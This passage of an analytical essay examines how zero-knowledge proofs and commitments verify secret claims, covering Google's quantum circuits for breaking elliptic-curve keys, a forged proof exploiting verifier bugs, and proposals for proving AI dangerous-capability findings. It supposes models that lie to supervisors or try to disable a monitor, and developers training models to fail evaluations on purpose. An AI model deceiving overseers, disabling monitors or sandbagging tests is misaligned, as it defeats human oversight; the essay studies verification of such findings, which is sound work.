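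4. It checks that the circuit stays within the size limits that Google claims.

A proof exists only if every check passes, and outsiders then see only the hash, the limits and the proof. The limits for the version with fewer qubits are 1,175 qubits, 17 million total operations, and an average of 2.7 million Toffoli gates per test.

Anyone can work out the cost of the whole attack from these limits. Shor's algorithm uses two 256-bit numbers, 512 bits in total. Taking 16 bits at a time requires 32 additions, and known shortcuts remove four of them. Each remaining addition also needs three lookups in a table of 2<sup>16</sup> points, at one Toffoli gate per entry. The total is

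28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 81 million,

which is within the 90 million that Google announced. The lookups need 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191.

The run takes billions of steps, so SP1 splits it into pieces of about 4 million instructions, proves each piece and merges the proofs. The merged proof is not zero-knowledge, so SP1 wraps it in a Groth16 proof, which is. Groth16 depends on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge such a proof, an irony that Babbush and colleagues point out. This weakness has no practical effect until someone builds such a computer.

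### What 9,024 correct answers show

Google took the test inputs from the circuit's own bytes, so any change to the circuit also changes the test. This prevents Google from picking inputs that a faulty circuit happens to get right, or from designing a circuit that works only on a fixed public list of inputs. The method again uses the Fiat-Shamir idea, with test inputs in place of a verifier's challenges.

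If a circuit gives wrong answers on a fraction *e* of all inputs, its chance of passing every test is (1 − *e*)<sup>9,024</sup>. For *e* = 1%, this is about 4 in 10<sup>40</sup>.

| Share of inputs with wrong answers | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests | Average number of tries to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 in 10<sup>40</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>39</sup> |
| 0.5% | 2 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
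| 0.19% | about 1 in 30 million | about 30 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 | 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 41% | 2.5 |

The last column matters because a prover can retry in private. Adding two operations that cancel each other out changes the circuit's bytes but not its behavior, and the new bytes produce a new set of test inputs. The prover can run these trials on an ordinary computer and make a proof only for a version that passes. The test therefore can't show that a circuit is right 99.9% of the time, but it rules out an error rate of 1%, because passing with that rate would take 10<sup>39</sup> attempts, which is infeasible.

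People have since used this trick. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to design smaller circuits for the same task, judged by the same kind of test. Entrants could vary a 48-bit number whose only effect was to change the test inputs. Of 400 accepted changes, 19 were mainly searches for more favorable inputs, and about half of the changes the organizers audited included such a search. The leading circuit in late July passed all its tests but failed on 0.19% of 100,000 independently chosen inputs.

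An error rate this low hardly matters to an attacker. Shor's algorithm runs the circuit on a superposition, a quantum state that combines a huge number of inputs. According to Babbush and colleagues, if 1% of the points in the superposition are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. The attacker can check a suspected private key by computing the matching public key, and rerun the algorithm if the key is wrong.

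Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* objects that the paper doesn't fully explain how errors build up over 28 additions. As a rough worst case, a 1% error rate per addition might spoil 28% of runs. The attacker would then need about 1.4 runs on average instead of one, so the attack would be slower but still practical.

### What the statement gives away and leaves open

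Babbush and colleagues concede that their statement reveals two facts about the method. The circuit does ordinary reversible arithmetic on a superposition, and the attack processes the key several bits at a time using tables. They argue that neither fact would surprise an expert, because all earlier designs had the first feature and all recent ones had the second. Their appendix also names the circuit's technique for clearing its temporary memory, which is common in recent work.

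The size limits give experts another clue about the secret circuit. Adding two points requires a division modulo a 256-bit prime, and earlier circuits used one extra qubit for each of about 512 steps to keep the division reversible. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* pointed out that a circuit of this type could not match Google's qubit count unless someone had found a way to avoid using that many extra qubits. Anyone looking for the secret therefore had a good idea where to start. Google could have hidden this clue by publishing looser limits, but the warning would have been weaker.

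The proof doesn't cover several of the steps needed to steal a coin using the circuit. Symbolic Software notes that it leaves out the rest of Shor's algorithm, and that the figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumes low error rates that engineers have achieved only on small machines. The first gap is minor because the rest of the algorithm is well known. The hardware estimate is much less certain, but publishing the circuit wouldn't have settled it either.

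### A forged proof with better figures

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof that Google's own verification software accepted and whose figures beat both of Google's circuits:

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
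| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Ryan's result came from mistakes in Google's program, not from a better attack. The program read the secret circuit from a file the prover supplied and, presumably to save proving time, did not check that the file was well formed. A malformed instruction could make the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The zkVM's cryptography worked correctly, since it proved that Google's program had accepted a secret input.

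The program also failed to enforce the basic rule that quantum gates must be reversible. Ryan's circuit could erase a qubit in a single step, which made it much easier to design. The circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it.

The qubit counter had no flaw that Ryan could exploit. The first working version of the forgery needed 1,288 qubits, so Ryan had to find a way to do the division with fewer qubits before it could beat both of Google's circuits.

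Ryan could have claimed any limit. Experts would have known at once that zero Toffoli gates was impossible, but a forged figure of 2 million would have looked like ordinary progress. Someone could have used such a proof to cause a panic in the cryptocurrency market. Trail of Bits reported the flaws to Google, and had found them only because Google had published its checking program with good instructions.

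On April 15, Babbush and colleagues submitted a revised paper with a corrected program and new proofs for both circuits. Trail of Bits agreed that the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims. Each proof comes with a verification key that identifies the checking program. The new program has a different key, so verifiers can reject proofs made with the old program.

The revision also changed how the program hashes a circuit, which gave both circuits new hashes. Google says the circuits are the same. Only someone who has a circuit can compute its old and new hashes, so outsiders can't check this claim. Google could have avoided the problem by having the new program publish the old hash as well.

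For two weeks, a researcher relying on the first proofs would have had no way to tell from them whether a circuit was genuine or forged. Ryan concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust rather than eliminate it, in this case from experts in quantum computing to programmers and cryptographers.

### An independent reconstruction

On June 1, 63 days after the announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published complete circuits of nearly the same size. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives figures for two versions that correspond to Google's:

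| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates per addition | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

The open circuits need about 1.5% more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer gates. (The last column uses the formula given earlier for all four circuits.)

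The main idea is a more efficient way to multiply and divide modulo a prime, which has two stages. To multiply by 3 modulo 7, for example, the circuit starts with the pair (7, 3) and repeats two steps. If the second number is odd, the circuit puts the smaller number first and subtracts it from the second. It then halves the second number. The pair becomes (3, 2), (3, 1), (1, 1) and finally (1, 0). The circuit records when it swapped and when it subtracted.

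It then goes through the record backward with a new pair. To multiply 2 by 3, it starts with (2, 0). At each step it doubles the second number, adds the first to it if the record shows a subtraction, and swaps the two if the record shows a swap, all modulo 7. The pair becomes (2, 2), (6, 2), (6, 4) and then (0, 6), so the answer is 6. Running the second stage in reverse divides by 3.

This saves space because the numbers in the first stage shrink as the record grows, so the record can use the qubits they free up. Earlier circuits carried extra numbers through the whole calculation. For 256-bit numbers, Schrottenloher's record takes up about 667 qubits and the second pair takes up 512, which together make up nearly all of the 1,192.

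Schrottenloher took the idea from an October 2025 paper by Google researchers Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*. It describes a quantum method for optimization problems, which needs the same kind of arithmetic. Several of the paper's authors also worked on the secret circuits.

In Schrottenloher's tests, the circuits gave the right answer on 10,000 random inputs. The paper gives a failure rate of at most about 1 in 10,000, but the tests alone don't establish a limit that low, because a circuit with three times that rate would still pass all 10,000 tests about 5% of the time. Anyone can run more tests because the code is public, whereas nobody outside Google can test Google's circuits.

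Once Google fixed the program, its proof gave strong evidence for the claimed figures, even before the open circuits were published. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) therefore understates the proof's value when it argues that the open circuits turned Google's claim from something people could not check into a confirmed result. The open circuits added evidence that didn't depend on Google's software. They show that circuits of this size exist, but not that Google had them in March, and only the first matters to someone deciding when to replace their cryptography.

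### Gidney's three objections

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement at Google, responded in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) on the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared. Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and wrote that the Google team had not expected its secret to last the year and knew that anyone who read its earlier paper could work out the idea. Gidney had enjoyed the experiment but concluded that "we should just publish openly."

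One of Gidney's reasons is that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest that Long and colleagues describe supports this. Eigen Labs launched it in late May, and over about eight weeks more than a hundred people and their AI agents produced over 400 accepted improvements.

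By July 26, the best circuit in the contest needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. It solved a slightly easier problem than Google's circuit did, because one of the two points was known in advance. Long and colleagues then adapted it to choose that point from a table, as the full attack requires. Their version needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, both still below Google's figures. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited open designs for the whole attack that use 24.9 to 28.2 million gates on 1,380 to 2,022 qubits. Google's faster version had needed up to 70 million gates.

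However, most of this progress built on Schrottenloher's open paper, so the contest is better evidence of the effect of publicity after a secret is out. Long and colleagues found no sign that the AI agents had made the connection to Google's earlier paper themselves. The agents used the idea only after Schrottenloher published it, but by then they had had only a few days to find it, and few people had joined the contest.

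Gidney's next objection is that knowing a solution exists can be a large part of finding it. The standard example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Other researchers learned from Google's proof how much smaller the circuit could be. It is unclear how much this helped Schrottenloher, who had already coauthored a leading paper on attacking elliptic curves with few qubits and might have found the idea anyway. In an early discussion on a mailing list of the US standards agency NIST, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), one participant called the results "not so surprising" and guessed that Google had used optimizations similar to those in another paper.

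Finally, publishing a proof reveals who holds the secret. Gidney wrote that if large quantum computers already existed, it would be foolish to announce that you alone knew how to make attacks far more efficient, because someone might force you to reveal the method. No such coercion seems to have happened in this case, perhaps because nobody could yet use the circuits. The danger would be greater with a secret that a thief could use immediately.

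An anonymous proof would reduce this danger, and Google's proof would have been just as valid without a name on it. But an anonymous author has little reputation to lose, so after the forgery in April, readers would have had good reason to suspect another bug.

### The case for the method

The warning was accurate, and some people acted on it before anyone outside Google had seen a circuit. Symbolic Software, a cryptography company, advised all its clients to design new systems with cryptography that resists quantum computers. It called Google's evidence strong but not conclusive, and reasoned that switching too early would waste some money while switching too late could expose private keys. It also asked independent teams to reproduce the result, which Schrottenloher soon did. The proof mattered most to people who didn't trust Google. If Google had published the same figures on its reputation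 alone, some clients would probably still have received the same advice.

The reconstruction is also limited evidence against zero-knowledge proofs, because no one extracted the circuit from the proof and the same team had published the key idea five months earlier. To keep such a secret, a team would have to look through its older papers first and perhaps withhold new work on related subjects. Gidney describes secrets as contagious for this reason. Better multiplication is useful for many purposes besides code-breaking, so withholding it would also slow harmless research.

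Symbolic Software worried instead about the precedent. A published circuit lets other researchers find mistakes, improve the design and learn from it, whereas a proof lets them check only the statement its author chose. The company considered Google a credible source but said less careful groups could follow its example. The contest shows how much other researchers can contribute when they have a design to work on. If everyone had relied on Google's figures, a year later they would have overestimated the resources needed for the attack by more than half.

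Google's coauthors drew different conclusions. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, quoted in *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, told people to assume from then on that researchers would withhold the best algorithms, by choice or under government pressure. Yet he later coauthored the paper on the open contest.

The value of 63 days of secrecy depends on how long the secret needs to last. Gidney puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%, and Google plans to replace its vulnerable cryptography by 2029, so the circuits would have had to stay secret for years to keep them from attackers. But a software vendor can often fix a flaw in weeks, and 63 days would cover most of the 90 days that Anthropic allows. Trail of Bits argues that even then, a proof can't replace publishing the details after the repair, because defenders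 need them too.

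## Which hazardous findings about AI could be proved

A program could check that a circuit added two points correctly, as in Google's proof, or that a video player wrote outside its memory, as in the Cheesecloth tests. It could also check that an exploit written by a model works. But a program can check only a small part of a claim about the pace of research inside a company, and people have to judge the rest.

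### A working exploit made by a model

The hashes that Anthropic published in April 2026 did not show that the sealed exploits worked or that Mythos Preview had written them. A proof of the following statement would show both:

> The model with weight commitment *W* received only the evaluators' prompt and tool outputs signed by the evaluators' server. It wrote a file with commitment *F*, and this file makes a named version of program *P* write outside its allotted memory.

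The developer would need a proof like FlashProve's for the model's replies and one like Cheesecloth's for the run of the program. Both proofs would refer to *F*, so the developer couldn't pair a useless file from the model with a working one from a human expert. Without the condition on the prompt, the developer could paste in an expert's exploit and ask the model to repeat it.

A stray write may be harmless, so the evaluators could set a harder task. For example, they could store a random 256-bit string in a file that only the machine's administrator can read, and require the exploit to print it. Nobody could guess the string, so an exploit that printed it must have got past the machine's protections. Proving a run of a whole operating system could take years at Cheesecloth's speed, but an enclave could run the test at close to normal speed and sign the result.

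Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators not to put hints in the prompt, and the programmers who wrote the success condition and the checking software. The proof would be most useful before the vendor repairs the flaw, though Gidney's objection that announcing a finding prompts others to look for it applies here too. After the repair, the developer can publish the exploit and anyone can run it.

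### A high score on secret weapons questions

Suppose a government institute holds a bank of 500 multiple-choice questions about pathogens, with four options each. The institute and the developer in the pathogen case could agree on this statement:

> In one run of the published test program, the model with weight commitment *W* chose the answer in the institute's key on at least 45 of 50 questions drawn at random from the bank with commitment *Q*.

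The test would then go as follows:

1. The institute publishes *Q*, which commits it to the questions and the key. It also publishes the test program, which fixes the wording around each question, the rule for picking tokens, the grading and the pass mark.
2. The developer publishes *W* before anyone has chosen the questions, so it can't train the model on them.
3. Each side picks a long random number and publishes a commitment to it. Both then open their commitments, and a hash of the two numbers determines the 50 questions. A side that dislikes the draw could refuse to open its number, so any refusal has to go on the public record.
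4. Both sides check the enclave's attestation and send it their files. The enclave compares the files with *W* and *Q*, runs the test, signs the word "pass" or "fail", and erases everything else.

A zero-knowledge proof would instead require one machine to hold both the weights and the questions. If the developer owns that machine, it can read the 50 questions. The two sides could avoid this by running the prover inside an enclave. Someone who broke the chip's security could then steal the weights and questions but couldn't forge a score, because the proof's soundness doesn't depend on the chip.

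The proofs would take little computation. By Pogorelec's figures for FlashProve, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model. Proving 50 questions and answers of 1,024 tokens each would take about 8 minutes on one H100, and checking the proofs would take about 14 minutes. But anyone who checks these proofs sees the questions and answers. To show the public only that the model passed, the developer would have to add a proof that covers the 50 smaller proofs and the grading.

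A model that guessed at random would have about 4 chances in 10<sup>22</sup> of passing. The limit of one run matters for better models. One with an 80% chance of getting each question right has about a 5% chance of passing, but a developer who could make 20 private attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one pass. With an enclave, the institute can enforce the limit because the test can't run without the institute's questions.

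### What a pass leaves unproved

A commitment to textbook questions looks just like a commitment to dangerous ones, so outsiders have to take the institute's word that the questions matter. A second institute, perhaps from another country, could inspect 20 questions drawn at random from the bank. If a fifth of the bank were trivial, the chance of drawing no trivial questions would be about 1%. The institute could also give the test to virologists and to novices with internet access, and publish their scores. A model that passed would be more alarming if few virologists could reach the pass mark than if most novices could. Biologists would still have to judge whether someone who knew the answers could do anything with them.

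The grading program would repeat any mistake in the answer key. An honest mistake will usually lower a good model's score, but a dishonest institute working with the developer could raise the model's score by building the key from its own answers.

The developer could still have trained the model on virology, and no existing proof of training could rule that out for a large model. The institute could instead give the same sealed test to models from several companies. If unrelated models also passed, the developer probably did not plant the ability.

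### Elicitation and the developer's incentives

The same weights can pass or fail a test depending on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited access can make evaluators miss dangerous abilities or overestimate them. Time also matters, and Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

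The statement must also specify which version of the model was tested. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators need a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. If that version passes, outsiders learn what a thief could get from the stolen weights, which may be much more than an ordinary customer could get from the product.

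If the evaluators fine-tune the model themselves, its weights no longer match *W*. The enclave must also sign a statement that a particular procedure produced the new weights from *W*. Someone must also check the fine-tuning data, since evaluators could teach the model the answers while claiming only to remove its refusals.

A developer may want to overstate a danger to look more advanced than its rivals or to encourage rules that would slow them down. It can put great effort into elicitation and announce only the best result. A pass under the procedure above would still be real, because the model produced the answers.

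A developer that wants to avoid restrictions or delays has the opposite incentive and a much easier task. It could leave the safeguards on, use poor prompts, or train the model to fail tests that look like this one. Each would produce a valid proof of a low score. So the institute should control the elicitation, and a "fail" means little unless it also reports how hard it tried.

### Hashmarks

A developer can also test its model without any institute, using the hashmarks of Bricman, which are public questions with hashed answers.

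Bricman's procedure for writing the questions reduces the risk of a faulty answer key. Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and for which their hashes match. This lets the auditor filter out disputed answers without learning the correct ones.

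A hashmark works only for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a different spelling gives a different hash. The institute's multiple-choice questions would be useless as a hashmark, since anyone could hash all four options.

Even with slow hashing, an attacker whose language model usually has the right answer among its first 100 guesses could check them all in less than two hours. Bricman replies that such a model already had the knowledge to some extent, but accepts that confirming the right answer could be valuable. The value of confirmation seems the more important point, because someone with 100 candidate recipes and no way to test them would learn which one the experts had chosen.

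The questions can also do harm by showing which subjects experts worry about. Bricman cites evidence that al-Qaeda began working on biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said that such weapons were easy to make. One remedy is to mix in harmless questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while missing every sensitive question, or 10% while answering all of them correctly.

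A developer can lie about its score on a hashmark. Bricman suggested that zero-knowledge proofs might one day prevent this, but the proof would have to cover the slow hashing that hinders attackers, which would hinder the prover too. For now, hashmarks are useful mainly to developers that want to know privately what their own models can do.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Knowing the answers to 50 questions is not the same as being able to do the work. A developer might therefore test whether its model helps people without training to carry out a laboratory procedure, using a harmless organism in place of a pathogen. It could prove a statement like this one:

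> The records with commitment *D*, which three named supervisors signed, show that 20 of the 40 novices who used the model succeeded, as did 8 of the 40 who worked without it.

The proof would confirm that the count was correct and the signatures were valid, but not that anything grew in a dish. A proof shows only that an output was computed correctly from its input, and here the input is what the supervisors recorded. If they had recorded 12 failures as successes, the proof would still be valid.

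Laboratory instruments could sign their own readings with a key held in a chip. This would make it harder to invent data, but someone could still put a purchased sample in the machine, so outsiders would have to trust whoever observed the experiment.

Cryptography would be more useful against selective reporting. Before the trial, the developer could publish commitments to the list of participants, their random assignment to the two groups, and the definition of success. It could then publish a commitment to each result on the day the supervisors signed it. After that, it couldn't drop novices who failed or choose an easier definition of success. At least one supervisor should be someone the developer doesn't pay.

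Even an honest trial would leave biologists to judge whether success with the harmless organism would carry over to a dangerous one.

### The warhead precedent

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They want to confirm that an object a country offers for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country won't let them learn its design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead without putting the secret data on any computer.

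A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through. These counts would form an image of the design, so the host country secretly preloads the detectors with other counts. Suppose a real warhead lets through 300, 700 and 500 neutrons at three positions. The host preloads 700, 300 and 500, and after the test every detector shows about 1,000. The preloaded counts include the same kind of random variation as real ones, so the totals for a genuine warhead reveal nothing about its design.

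If a fake lets through 450 neutrons at the first position, that detector shows about 1,150. Random variation at this level is about 32, so the inspectors would notice. The host could try to hide the difference by preloading 550 instead of 700. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A host that adjusted one set to suit the fake would escape detection half the time in a single round, but only about once in a thousand times over ten rounds.

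The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, then built a version and used it to compare arrangements of metal cubes. Its detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

The method shows only that two objects match, so the inspectors need a reference warhead that they know is real. One solution is to take one from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Similarly, evaluators could require the AI model they test to match the commitment that customers of the company's public service use to check their replies.

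The laboratory trial has no equally good reference to check results against. Inspectors could compare the novices' product with a sample from a government laboratory, but a match wouldn't show who made the product or whether the model helped.

### Transcripts of a model misbehaving

Suppose a developer reports that its model lied to its supervisors or tried to disable a monitor. Anyone can type such a transcript, so a proof that the model produced it would be useful:

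> The model with weight commitment *W*, given the context with commitment *C*, produced the transcript with commitment *T*. The passages published here are part of that context and transcript.

The context includes the instructions, the user's messages and any tool outputs. It needs as much attention as the reply, because the developer may have told the model to play a villain or invented the tool outputs that provoked the reply.

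Most of a transcript like this is usually safe to publish. If the developer commits to each passage separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, the developer can black out the few dangerous passages and publish the rest. Outsiders can then check that the visible passages belong to the committed transcript and see where passages are missing.

A genuine transcript may still show misbehavior that is rare. The developer could have tried a million prompts, or made trivial changes to one prompt, such as adding a space, until the model misbehaved. It would be more informative to prove how often the model misbehaves, for instance by proving that a published classifier flagged 30 of 10,000 conversations drawn at random from a committed log. Outsiders would then have to trust that the developer logged everything and that the classifier recognizes misbehavior. Whether a false statement was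 a lie or a mistake is a matter of interpretation, and people who have read the transcript may disagree.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but paid it nothing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

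According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The public case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the redacted case is stronger.

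Anthropic could have proved a statement such as:

> An analysis program published in advance, run on the benchmark scores with commitment *S*, gives a growth rate since October 2025 that is at least 1.5 times the earlier rate.

It could have done the same for a redacted measure, showing that the measure had doubled without revealing its values. Separate proofs could have covered the scores of unreleased models. However, the analysis would have to be fixed in advance. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analysis choices, so a company that could choose its analysis after seeing the results could prove whichever figure it preferred.

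A commitment would have been simpler and probably more useful. Anthropic and METR could both have signed a commitment to all the evidence METR saw. Once the information no longer helped competitors, Anthropic could open the commitment, and readers could check METR's reasoning against the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. With a commitment, Congress could confirm that it had received the same files METR saw.

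A public proof could not have covered some of the redacted material, because the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof has to know the claim, even though the data behind it stays hidden. METR reports that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The main uncertainty was also about interpretation rather than arithmetic, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. That estimate requires comparing Anthropic's actual progress with what its staff would have achieved without AI, which no log records. As with laboratory records, a proof could show only who had signed the headcount figures and interviews.

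An accurate statement can also leave out important doubts. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. A valid proof that the central estimate was below 2 would also have left out that possibility.

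METR could point this out because it had read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The trusted examiner

Unlike a proof, an examiner can ask for missing evidence and criticize an argument. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case relied on a survey about the use of the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing. A proof that Anthropic had calculated the survey results correctly would not have revealed any of these problems.

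The examiner's independence depends partly on terms that the developer sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have since received almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact the evidence, as the November assessment showed.

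An examiner can also be deceived. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what readers would not. But METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to manipulate the review. If a developer published cryptographic commitments to its logs every day, it couldn't rewrite the logs after learning that an examiner was coming, though it could still have logged false data from the start.

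For the pathogen announcement, a few biologists from different governments could read the transcripts in a guarded room at the developer's offices. They could judge the danger directly, whereas a proof would cover only a test score. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already protect secrets with guarded rooms, background checks and temporary accounts. They also think enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them on a large scale.

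The examiners would be more convincing if they could show that the transcripts came from the model in question and that nobody had edited them. A commitment and a proof of the model's output could provide that. For each of the five findings, people would still have to supply or judge something that the cryptography doesn't cover:

| Finding | What a proof or enclave could confirm | What this would show | Whom outsiders must still trust |
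|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | The committed model wrote a file that breaks a named program | The flaw is real, and the model can exploit it | The evaluators who wrote the prompt and the success condition |
| High score on secret weapons questions | The model matched the key on at least 45 of 50 questions | The model can give the answers in the key | The institute that wrote the questions and key |
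| Laboratory trial with novices | The signed records contain the stated results | The counting is right, and nobody changed the records after signing | The supervisors who watched the work |
| Transcripts of misbehavior | The model produced the transcript from the committed context | The transcript is genuine | Whoever supplied the context, kept the log and interpreted the behavior |
| AI speeding up AI research | The committed data give the stated growth rate under a fixed analysis | The calculation is right | The staff who supplied the data and the examiner who interpreted them |

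Outsiders who rely on an enclave must also trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine, while those who rely on a proof must trust the people who wrote and checked the verification software.
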